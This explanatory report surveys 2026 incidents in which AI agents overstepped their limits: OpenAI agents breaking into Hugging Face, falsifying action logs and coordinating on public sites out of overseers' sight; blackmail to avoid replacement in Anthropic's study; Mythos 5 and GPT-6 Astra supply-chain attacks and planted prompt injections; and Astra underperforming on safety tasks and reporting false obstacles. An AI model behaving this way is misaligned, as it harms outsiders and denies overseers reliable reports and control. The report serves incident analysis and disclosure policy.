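Agents were back on the internet early the next day. That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory that other agents could see, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

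The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget found the board. It took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed rules for working together, such as posting HOLD or VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

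On 9 July, agents broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base with freer internet access. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent used a previously unknown flaw to extract a Hugging Face server's own secrets.

Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

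The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and made the attack public three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent system". The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried to use leading AI models to help analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it turned to another model, GLM.

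On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage and took control of a group of its research servers.

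The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

### The causes OpenAI found

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the attack.

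**Reward hacking.** Training had rewarded agents for cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to publish a social media post showing a particular time, but the site didn't let it set the time. It gained full control of the machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that agents tampered with their surroundings more and more often over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

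**Persistence.** The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Some of this may be because they had more time to find it.

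**Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. The company believes the research model generalised from this training and learned to improvise other ways to communicate when it did not have the tool. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

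Agents often treated each other's messages as instructions. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection because the message came from a source with no authority over the agent, but in this case the source was another OpenAI agent.

Tasks that no model has solved are not necessarily impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's developers think 30–40% of the tasks, or at least 269, can't be solved using the intended flaw. If they are right, models had already solved about 70 of these, presumably by getting the flag another way. OpenAI's version of the test would not have caught this, because it checked only whether the flag was correct.

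### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task from published information about the test, and could have submitted it for full marks. This casts doubt on early reports suggesting that the agents were simply trying to steal the answers.

They didn't, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. According to the paper, a solution must use the intended flaw, and the agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them if they had found the flag another way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag. The agents spent much of their work on the board trying to trick this scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym attempts that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never built such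 a scorer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
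| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or records. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and an agent might have wanted records of other attempts for either purpose. The early reports therefore left out the most common motive, though many agents did want answers. OpenAI's technical report still says the agents were looking for solutions, while its blog post adds that many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy the scorer days after finding the right flag.

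Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. Several deliberately risked crashing their own runs to test ways of fooling the scorer. One was reluctant to end its run early because it had a lot of computing budget left, but under pressure from other agents it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents like this one thought they were already disqualified, so they had little to lose. But others set up scripts to send the board information about the scorer after their own runs had finished, which could only help other agents. An agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do that, so reward hacking can't be the whole explanation.

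### Falsified records

The agents also used deception. They developed ways to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have displayed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST".

The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents had not yet found a way to delete the evidence that they had seen a flag. METR can't rule out subtler changes.

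OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. But METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs, but METR's finding is still a problem for anyone who relies on logs to establish what an agent did.

The agents also misled Hugging Face. One proposed a malicious change to the company's private code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but METR found little sign that they were trying to hide from people.

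That last finding is less certain because METR had only six days at OpenAI and most transcripts were extremely long. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. Sol's summary of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A second Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR worried that Sol's summaries were too charitable and could not rule out that some were deliberately misleading.

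### What the agents wrote about permission

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were asking for more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The agents' recorded reasoning partly explains this.

Some agents recognised that they probably had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but added, "Yet goal solution." A third noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

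METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of understanding, so nobody knows how many of the 700 agents had it. But METR found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. The agents wrote these notes while deciding what to do, as the agent in the Sepolia case did. OpenAI also says it tries not to train models on their written reasoning, so they should have less incentive to make it look good.

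At least one agent declined to take part after seeing that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, which it judged to be "malicious activity". Others took part but rejected some actions. One found a key that would have let it delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to do so, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner from an account it had broken into. An agent called 38148C vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The agent that found the 14 leaked credentials and first got secrets out of Hugging Face was also called 38148C.

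No agent alerted a human, though METR's search found between three and six that considered it. One came across evidence of the breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report a problem, and they do not seem to have looked for one.

### Misconfigured tests at other companies

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside systems in 2026, but the companies traced those intrusions to misconfigured tests. A hacking test gives an agent permission to attack something. If the testers accidentally leave the agent connected to the internet, it may mistake a real company for part of the test and attack it.

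An agent that sincerely believes this has not overreached, although the company it attacks may suffer just as much. Correcting the test would prevent the attack, but giving the agent better aims might not, because an agent with exactly the testers' aims could make the same mistake.

However, a misconfigured test explains only how a model reached a real system. If the model then found customer records, realised that the company was real and carried on, it would be in much the same position as OpenAI's agents. Investigators could check for this using the same methods as for the PocketOS deletion, by reading the model's reasoning from before and after it saw evidence that the company was real, and by rerunning the test with a clear notice that the target was real.

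### Was it a failure of containment or alignment?

One reading is that OpenAI failed to contain agents it should have expected to look for a way out. It was testing their ability to hack, with safeguards off, and had given them a shared service connected to the internet. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the tests continued or soon resumed. Hugging Face also had security flaws that a human attacker could have used.

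OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and after the 27 June alert they found the right test but let it keep running.

The other reading is that the agents were misaligned, and the weak sandbox only allowed their misalignment to do damage. The message board began in training tasks about spreadsheets and proteins, so the hacking test can't explain all of the behaviour. In the test, the agents also had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting around that rule. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned and has found behaviour in training that probably encouraged those actions.

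In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. This suggests that clearer limits might have prevented much of the harm. But the agents that called the attack unauthorised already understood the limit, at least roughly. If a model respects the limit only when reminded, its developer has to include a reminder in every test.

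The alignment reading explains better why the agents attacked Hugging Face, while the containment reading explains better why they succeeded.

### Permissions and aims

A permission rule could have stopped the attack. The agents needed to download packages, but they didn't need to leave files or folders where other agents could read them, or make Artifactory fetch things from the internet. OpenAI could have given each agent a separate, read-only set of packages, and had good reason to after what its staff saw in May and June.

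OpenAI had already forbidden internet access, but the agents got around the ban by finding flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about. Agents this capable can get around a rule if the software that enforces it has flaws. A read-only set of packages inside the sandbox would have been safer than a ban enforced by a complicated shared service, because the agents would have had much less to attack.

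Better aims would also have prevented the attack. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and an agent that shared this aim would have reported that it could not solve the task. Unlike Copilot, these agents had enough information to recognize the problem, and some noted it in writing. By these two tests, this is a case for AI control, because either remedy would have prevented the attack and OpenAI could not rely on the agents to have the right aims.

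But nearly all the agents would have needed those better aims. METR counted 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. If better training had made each of them 99% likely to refuse, and they had decided independently, the chance of at least one going ahead would still have been 1 − 0.99⁵³³, or more than 99%. In reality their decisions were not independent, since most of the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages. A handful of agents would also have achieved much less than the 700 agents did by sharing every credential and technique they found.

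## Tests of whether agents abuse their access

The break-in at Hugging Face happened once, in circumstances nobody had planned. In a test, researchers can put many models in the same situation, repeat it and change one detail at a time. They can also give an agent a reason to turn against the organisation it works for. METR left such provoked misbehaviour out of its catalogue of incidents, but a test may be the only way to see how an agent behaves in such a conflict before one arises at a real company.

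### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to the email of an invented company, as an office agent might have. In one scenario, Claude learned from the emails that the company planned to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. Claude threatened to tell the executive's wife and superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025).

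The researchers tested 16 models, including several versions of Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found harmful behaviour across them. Fortune (2025) reports that the models would normally refuse harmful requests, but sometimes used blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they could not otherwise meet their goals.

*Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that some models acted to preserve their own autonomy, and others to achieve a goal the company had given them that now conflicted with its new direction. These could be different faults. A model that resists replacement seems to put some value on its own continued operation, whereas a model that keeps pursuing an old goal may just be following an earlier instruction too rigidly. To tell them apart, researchers need runs with only the threat of replacement, runs with only the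 goal conflict, and control runs with neither.

The models in the study are more than a year old, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the results are poor evidence of how often current models would do this.

### An insider with a valid login

Security engineers call an employee who misuses legitimate access an insider threat, and DLA Piper applies the term to these agents. In the blackmail scenario, the model read emails it was allowed to read and sent one it was allowed to send. The threat didn't reveal a secret to the executive, who already knew about his own affair. Software that checks only who may read and send email would have allowed both actions.

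Siu and colleagues point out that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on its context. Deleting a file, for example, might be routine cleaning or the destruction of evidence. Under their framework, the blackmail would be a violation because it serves no objective the company authorised. But to detect that, a checker has to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. They define functions that would supply this information, but do not claim that anyone can build perfect ones. They also assume an attacker who manipulates what the agent reads, and the blackmail scenario had none.

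The steps of a harmful plan may also look innocent one at a time. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that authorised actions can cause harm together even when none is harmful alone.

Companies limit what human insiders can do by requiring two people to approve a large payment, keeping logs, and dismissing or prosecuting employees who abuse their access. Some of these measures work less well on agents. If the second approver is a copy of the same model, it may share the first one's faults. Agents may also encourage each other, as they did at Hugging Face. The threat of dismissal could even backfire, since the prospect of replacement was one of the triggers for the blackmail.

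In other ways, an agent is easier to investigate than an employee, because its developer can often read its reasoning and rerun it from the same point.

### Was the test too contrived?

Anthropic itself emphasised that it had pushed the models towards blackmail by limiting their choices, according to Fortune. A model that can only blackmail someone or fail will presumably choose blackmail more often than one that could also complain to a manager. Most office agents have more options than that and rarely come across compromising information about the person about to replace them. So the share of runs that ended in blackmail can't be used to predict how often agents would blackmail people in real offices.

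The researchers replied that models from different companies behaved consistently, which they thought suggested a more fundamental risk than "a quirk of any particular company's approach". This consistency makes it unlikely that a mistake in one company's training was to blame. But the scenarios were designed to push all the models in the same direction, so a sceptic would also expect some consistency.

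The models may also have been role-playing. The scenario's affair, threatened machine and secret in an inbox make a familiar plot, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may continue it the way such stories usually go. If a model with real email access blackmailed the executive for this reason, the harm to him would be the same. But the explanation affects what we should expect elsewhere, because an agent that misbehaves only in situations that resemble a thriller would be fairly safe to use for routine accounting. Agents misusing their access in situations that nobody had scripted would be stronger evidence.

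### Attacks on real people during a British test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally discovered agents abusing their access. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, which had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

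AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. The agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything to reach their targets, as OpenAI's agents had to that same month.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
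| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This is about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for other agents, and later agents found and used them. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to real people so that they, or their AI coding tools, would run them. iTnews'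 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent planted a prompt injection for any AI assistant that might review its code. This attack was like EchoLeak, but with an agent as the attacker.

The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

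Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. He was more surprised that AISI had run the agents without a network sandbox. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope.

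These faults don't explain all of the agents' behavior. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points out that some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The missing classifiers explain why nothing stopped an agent from trying to deceive a maintainer, but not why it tried.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI then turned the incident into a test. On 28 September it published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber classifiers switched off but this time with the whole internet simulated. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the researchers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, and it then proposed attacking a target outside the scope of the test. In a complete attack, it wrote malicious code for someone else's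 software and created fake identities. It made harmless contributions to gain trust, then posted supportive comments from other fake accounts until the reviewer accepted the code.

Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. It would be easy to conclude that Astra is almost five times as willing to attack outsiders as Sol. But a completed attack requires skill as well as willingness:

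share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

The results would have been the same if both models had tried in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, including using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. So its willingness may well have risen too, but we can't tell by how much from the completion rates alone.

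AISI also rewrote the task to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified these attacks by saying that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer would want an agent to ask first, and a person who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, but asking gives little protection if the agent accepts a vague automatic message as consent.

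### OpenAI's own tests and a shelved release

OpenAI's results for the same model look much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

Both sets of results could be right. Few coding tasks resemble AISI's test, in which a model faces a hard hacking problem after a record of failure. A model may overreach less often in everyday work and still do more damage in the rare situation where it has both a strong incentive and the skill. An average over ordinary tasks would barely reflect that increase in damage.

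Some of the drop in flags could mean that Astra's misbehaviour is harder to see, if the flags depended partly on its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests that included this instruction. It later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

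In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had observed. OpenAI was therefore willing to hold back a model for overreach it had found itself, before any customer was affected.

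TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against riskier cybersecurity help and an extra review for customers who want wider access. Those measures limit what users can get from the model, but they are not evidence that it stays within its scope. Its skill has not declined. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts in an AISI test with the cyber guardrails off. AISI had expected that network to defeat every model released in 2026.

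### When a model suspects a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. Agents are good at inferring facts about their surroundings from such clues. In an experiment AISI summarised in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, worked out the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

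A model that suspects a test might behave better in order to pass. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only doing the task. Or the model might behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Suppose it takes a share q of the runs for simulations and attacks in a share a of those. In the runs it takes for real, it attacks in a share b. Researchers then observe an attack rate of:

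r = qa + (1 − q)b

To predict what the model will do at work, we need to know b. If Astra took 80% of AISI's runs for simulations, an observed rate of 29.2% would be compatible with a b of zero if a was 36.5%, and with a b of 100% if a was 11.5%. So we can infer very little about b from the observed rate unless we know what the model believed.

Testers sometimes cause a false belief, as in the misconfigured tests that Anthropic reviewed, where they instructed Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The AISI incident is harder to excuse this way. iTnews quotes the Mythos 5 agent reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", although the agent then seems to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the test.

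AISI and Anthropic investigated this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the attack, and published their findings on 23 October. AISI gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model either agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

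The model never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. AISI describes this as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Its errors might also have been one-sided because it had seen so many simulations in training that it expected them. That could explain the false beliefs, but not the runs in which the model accepted that the attack was harmful and went ahead.

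In this test, correcting the information did not stop Mythos 5, so its behaviour looks much more like disregard than an honest mistake. Nobody has published such an experiment for the PocketOS deletion.

Anthropic's replays also help answer the objection that such tests force models to misbehave. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point, while three other models did so in 0–13% under similar conditions. The other models usually did something else, so the situation did not compel an attack. The 83% is not Mythos 5's normal rate, because the replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs.

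Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But it also said the failures point to wider problems with how the model behaves when it is being evaluated, not just in hacking tests.

### Permissions and aims in the tests

A permission rule would probably have prevented the attacks during AISI's July test. AISI could have limited the agents to the sites that supply the tools they needed to download. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had good reason to use them here. Agents that shared AISI's aims would not have carried out the attacks either, because AISI wanted to measure hacking skill and did not want to harass strangers. Either remedy would have been enough, as at Hugging Face.

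By contrast, the blackmail scenario points to misalignment when judged by the two questions used for the earlier cases. The invented company could have required a person to approve every email the agent sent, but then the agent would have saved little work, and the person might soon have approved messages by reflex. A narrower rule is hard to imagine, because an office agent has to read the company's email and write to its executives. An agent that shared the company's aims would have let the company replace it.

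A company that can't rely on its agent's aims could use software to scan each outgoing message and hold back any that contain a threat. An explicit threat would be easy to catch, but the software could miss a veiled one, such as a message telling the executive that the agent hopes his family is well and that it would be a pity if the replacement went ahead.

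## The German wiki incident and what must be reported

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks using a German website as a message board. According to Reuters, OpenAI had known about this for weeks without making it public. Yet it had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. The company says it handled the two cases differently because it saw the break-in as a security incident and the message board as a case of misalignment.

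### A message board on a dormant website

DseWiki is a wiki for German-speaking programmers, and anyone can edit it. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents began posting there in mid-May and continued for about six weeks. Published counts range from just over 15,000 edits to around 18,000 posts, and the higher figure is more than 400 a day.

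The agents were taking a timed test. They could read web pages, but OpenAI did not want them to post anything online. On the wiki they exchanged answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions unnoticed. Some also discussed impersonating the site's moderators or planting code that would run in visitors' browsers, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. In June, a moderator began deleting the pages. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that one agent noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and directed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

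The posts carried 3,700 different names, but one agent could use several, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part.

### How outsiders found it

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August. They were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agent activity, and according to The Next Web, nobody had tipped them off. They and two colleagues reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

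About half the usernames referred to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This was weak evidence, since anyone can choose a username and Azure has many customers. A better clue, described by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, was that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

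Six groups of volunteer investigators soon identified over 10 other sites that agents had used in the same way, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. Byrd told Fortune that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the original report. Outsiders can find only the messages that agents left on public pages, so there may be more sites.

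### Why OpenAI had not disclosed it

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the company's statement in full. OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards. It considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already published of agents using the internet in unintended ways. In the Hugging Face incident, it said it followed "a traditional security incident response playbook", working with the victim and informing the public. OpenAI (2026) adds that it had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done.

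Similarity to known behaviour is a reasonable test for whether an incident belongs in a research paper, because readers may learn little from another example. But the people who run an affected website need to know what happened to it, even if researchers already know the behaviour. DseWiki's moderators would not have learned from a system card whose agents were filling their pages.

OpenAI may also have had less principled reasons. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, and that OpenAI denied its lawyers had done so. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer.

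Experts also disagree about whether the wiki incident was a security incident. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called it a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputes that. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not need to break in to post. Their discussion of planting code supports Olejnik's view, but the researchers who found the posts say they do not know exactly what the agents did.

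### From research reports to notices

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with the six cases, including the search for leaked API keys. IT-Online reports that the company will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These are still a researcher's criteria, and OpenAI could again have decided under them that the wiki incident was too similar to earlier cases to report. The company says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

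On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of affected organisations through a separate process, starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site through misaligned behaviour. According to MeriTalk, the activity included using exposed credentials and "agent spam", OpenAI's name for posts that can alter a site and need cleaning up. Using public wikis as message boards falls into this category.

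OpenAI also revised its view of the Hugging Face break-in, which it had first understood primarily as a security issue. It now attributed the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". By then it had accepted that misalignment could cause a security incident and could affect outsiders who needed to be told.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) cautions that a notice does not prove that agents hacked the recipient or took private data. OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public.

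Some notices arrived late. An agent bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 Nvidia AI chips, which costs more than $500,000 a day. It expects the review to take months, and three months at that rate would cost at least $45 million.

### What counts as the vulnerability?

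Security engineers have established ways of reporting a flaw. EchoLeak has a catalogue number, so people discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw. Aim told Microsoft about it privately and published only after the fix. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives attackers less chance to use a flaw before the vendor repairs it. When a company loses people's data, breach notification laws require it to tell them, which is why Meta filed its notice in Maine.

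The wiki incident has no such number, and the lack of one has already caused confusion. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has three entries that cover it. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the incident to spring 2024, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts its start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combines it with the Hugging Face attack. Someone counting entries could mistake one incident for three.

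Assigning a number would be easier than deciding what it should refer to. Software vulnerabilities, such as the flaws in Artifactory, belong to particular versions of a program, and engineers can usually point to the code that causes them. But a model's tendency to look for forbidden ways to communicate comes from its training as a whole. It may appear in only some runs, and nobody outside the company can test for it if the model is unreleased.

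Researchers could still describe such a tendency precisely enough for others to check. They would need to report the model version, the conditions and how often the behaviour occurred. OpenAI has published something close to this about GPT-6 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes it at length. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety tasks the model added unnecessary steps, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capability versions.

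Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Marcus Williams, who discussed the results, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as questionable but avoided refusing openly. The monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it.

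### Who is affected, and what would fix it?

The immediate harm in the Astra case was to OpenAI's own safety research. Nobody broke into anything, and no outsider lost data. If that research helps to make later models safe, the people who will live with those models are affected too, but a company can't send each of them a notice. Breach notification therefore helps little here, and a public report is more useful.

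When an incident has an identifiable victim, OpenAI lets the victim decide whether to make it public. This protects organisations that do not want to reveal a weakness. Mackenzie Arnold, whom Mowshowitz cites in another post, points out that other reporting systems, including those for cyber incidents, allow a delay of at most 90 days and almost never defer to the victim's wishes. One reason is that a company could bribe or threaten a victim into silence. The public also has an interest in knowing, since the same model may affect other sites.

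Coordinated disclosure is also hard to apply because it depends on a fix that makes the flaw safe to discuss. Microsoft could test its repair of EchoLeak by sending the same kind of email again. OpenAI can stop a run, block a website or retrain a model, but blocking DseWiki would have left the other sites open, and retraining may remove the tendency or only make it less visible. Since Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, a clean record after retraining would also be weaker evidence than before.

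If companies kept quiet until they had a proven fix, they might never publish. They also have less reason to wait than they would with a software flaw, because early news of a software flaw helps attackers use it, while news that a model swaps test answers on a wiki helps them very little. Companies would still need to remove any working credentials or details of unpatched flaws from the reports.

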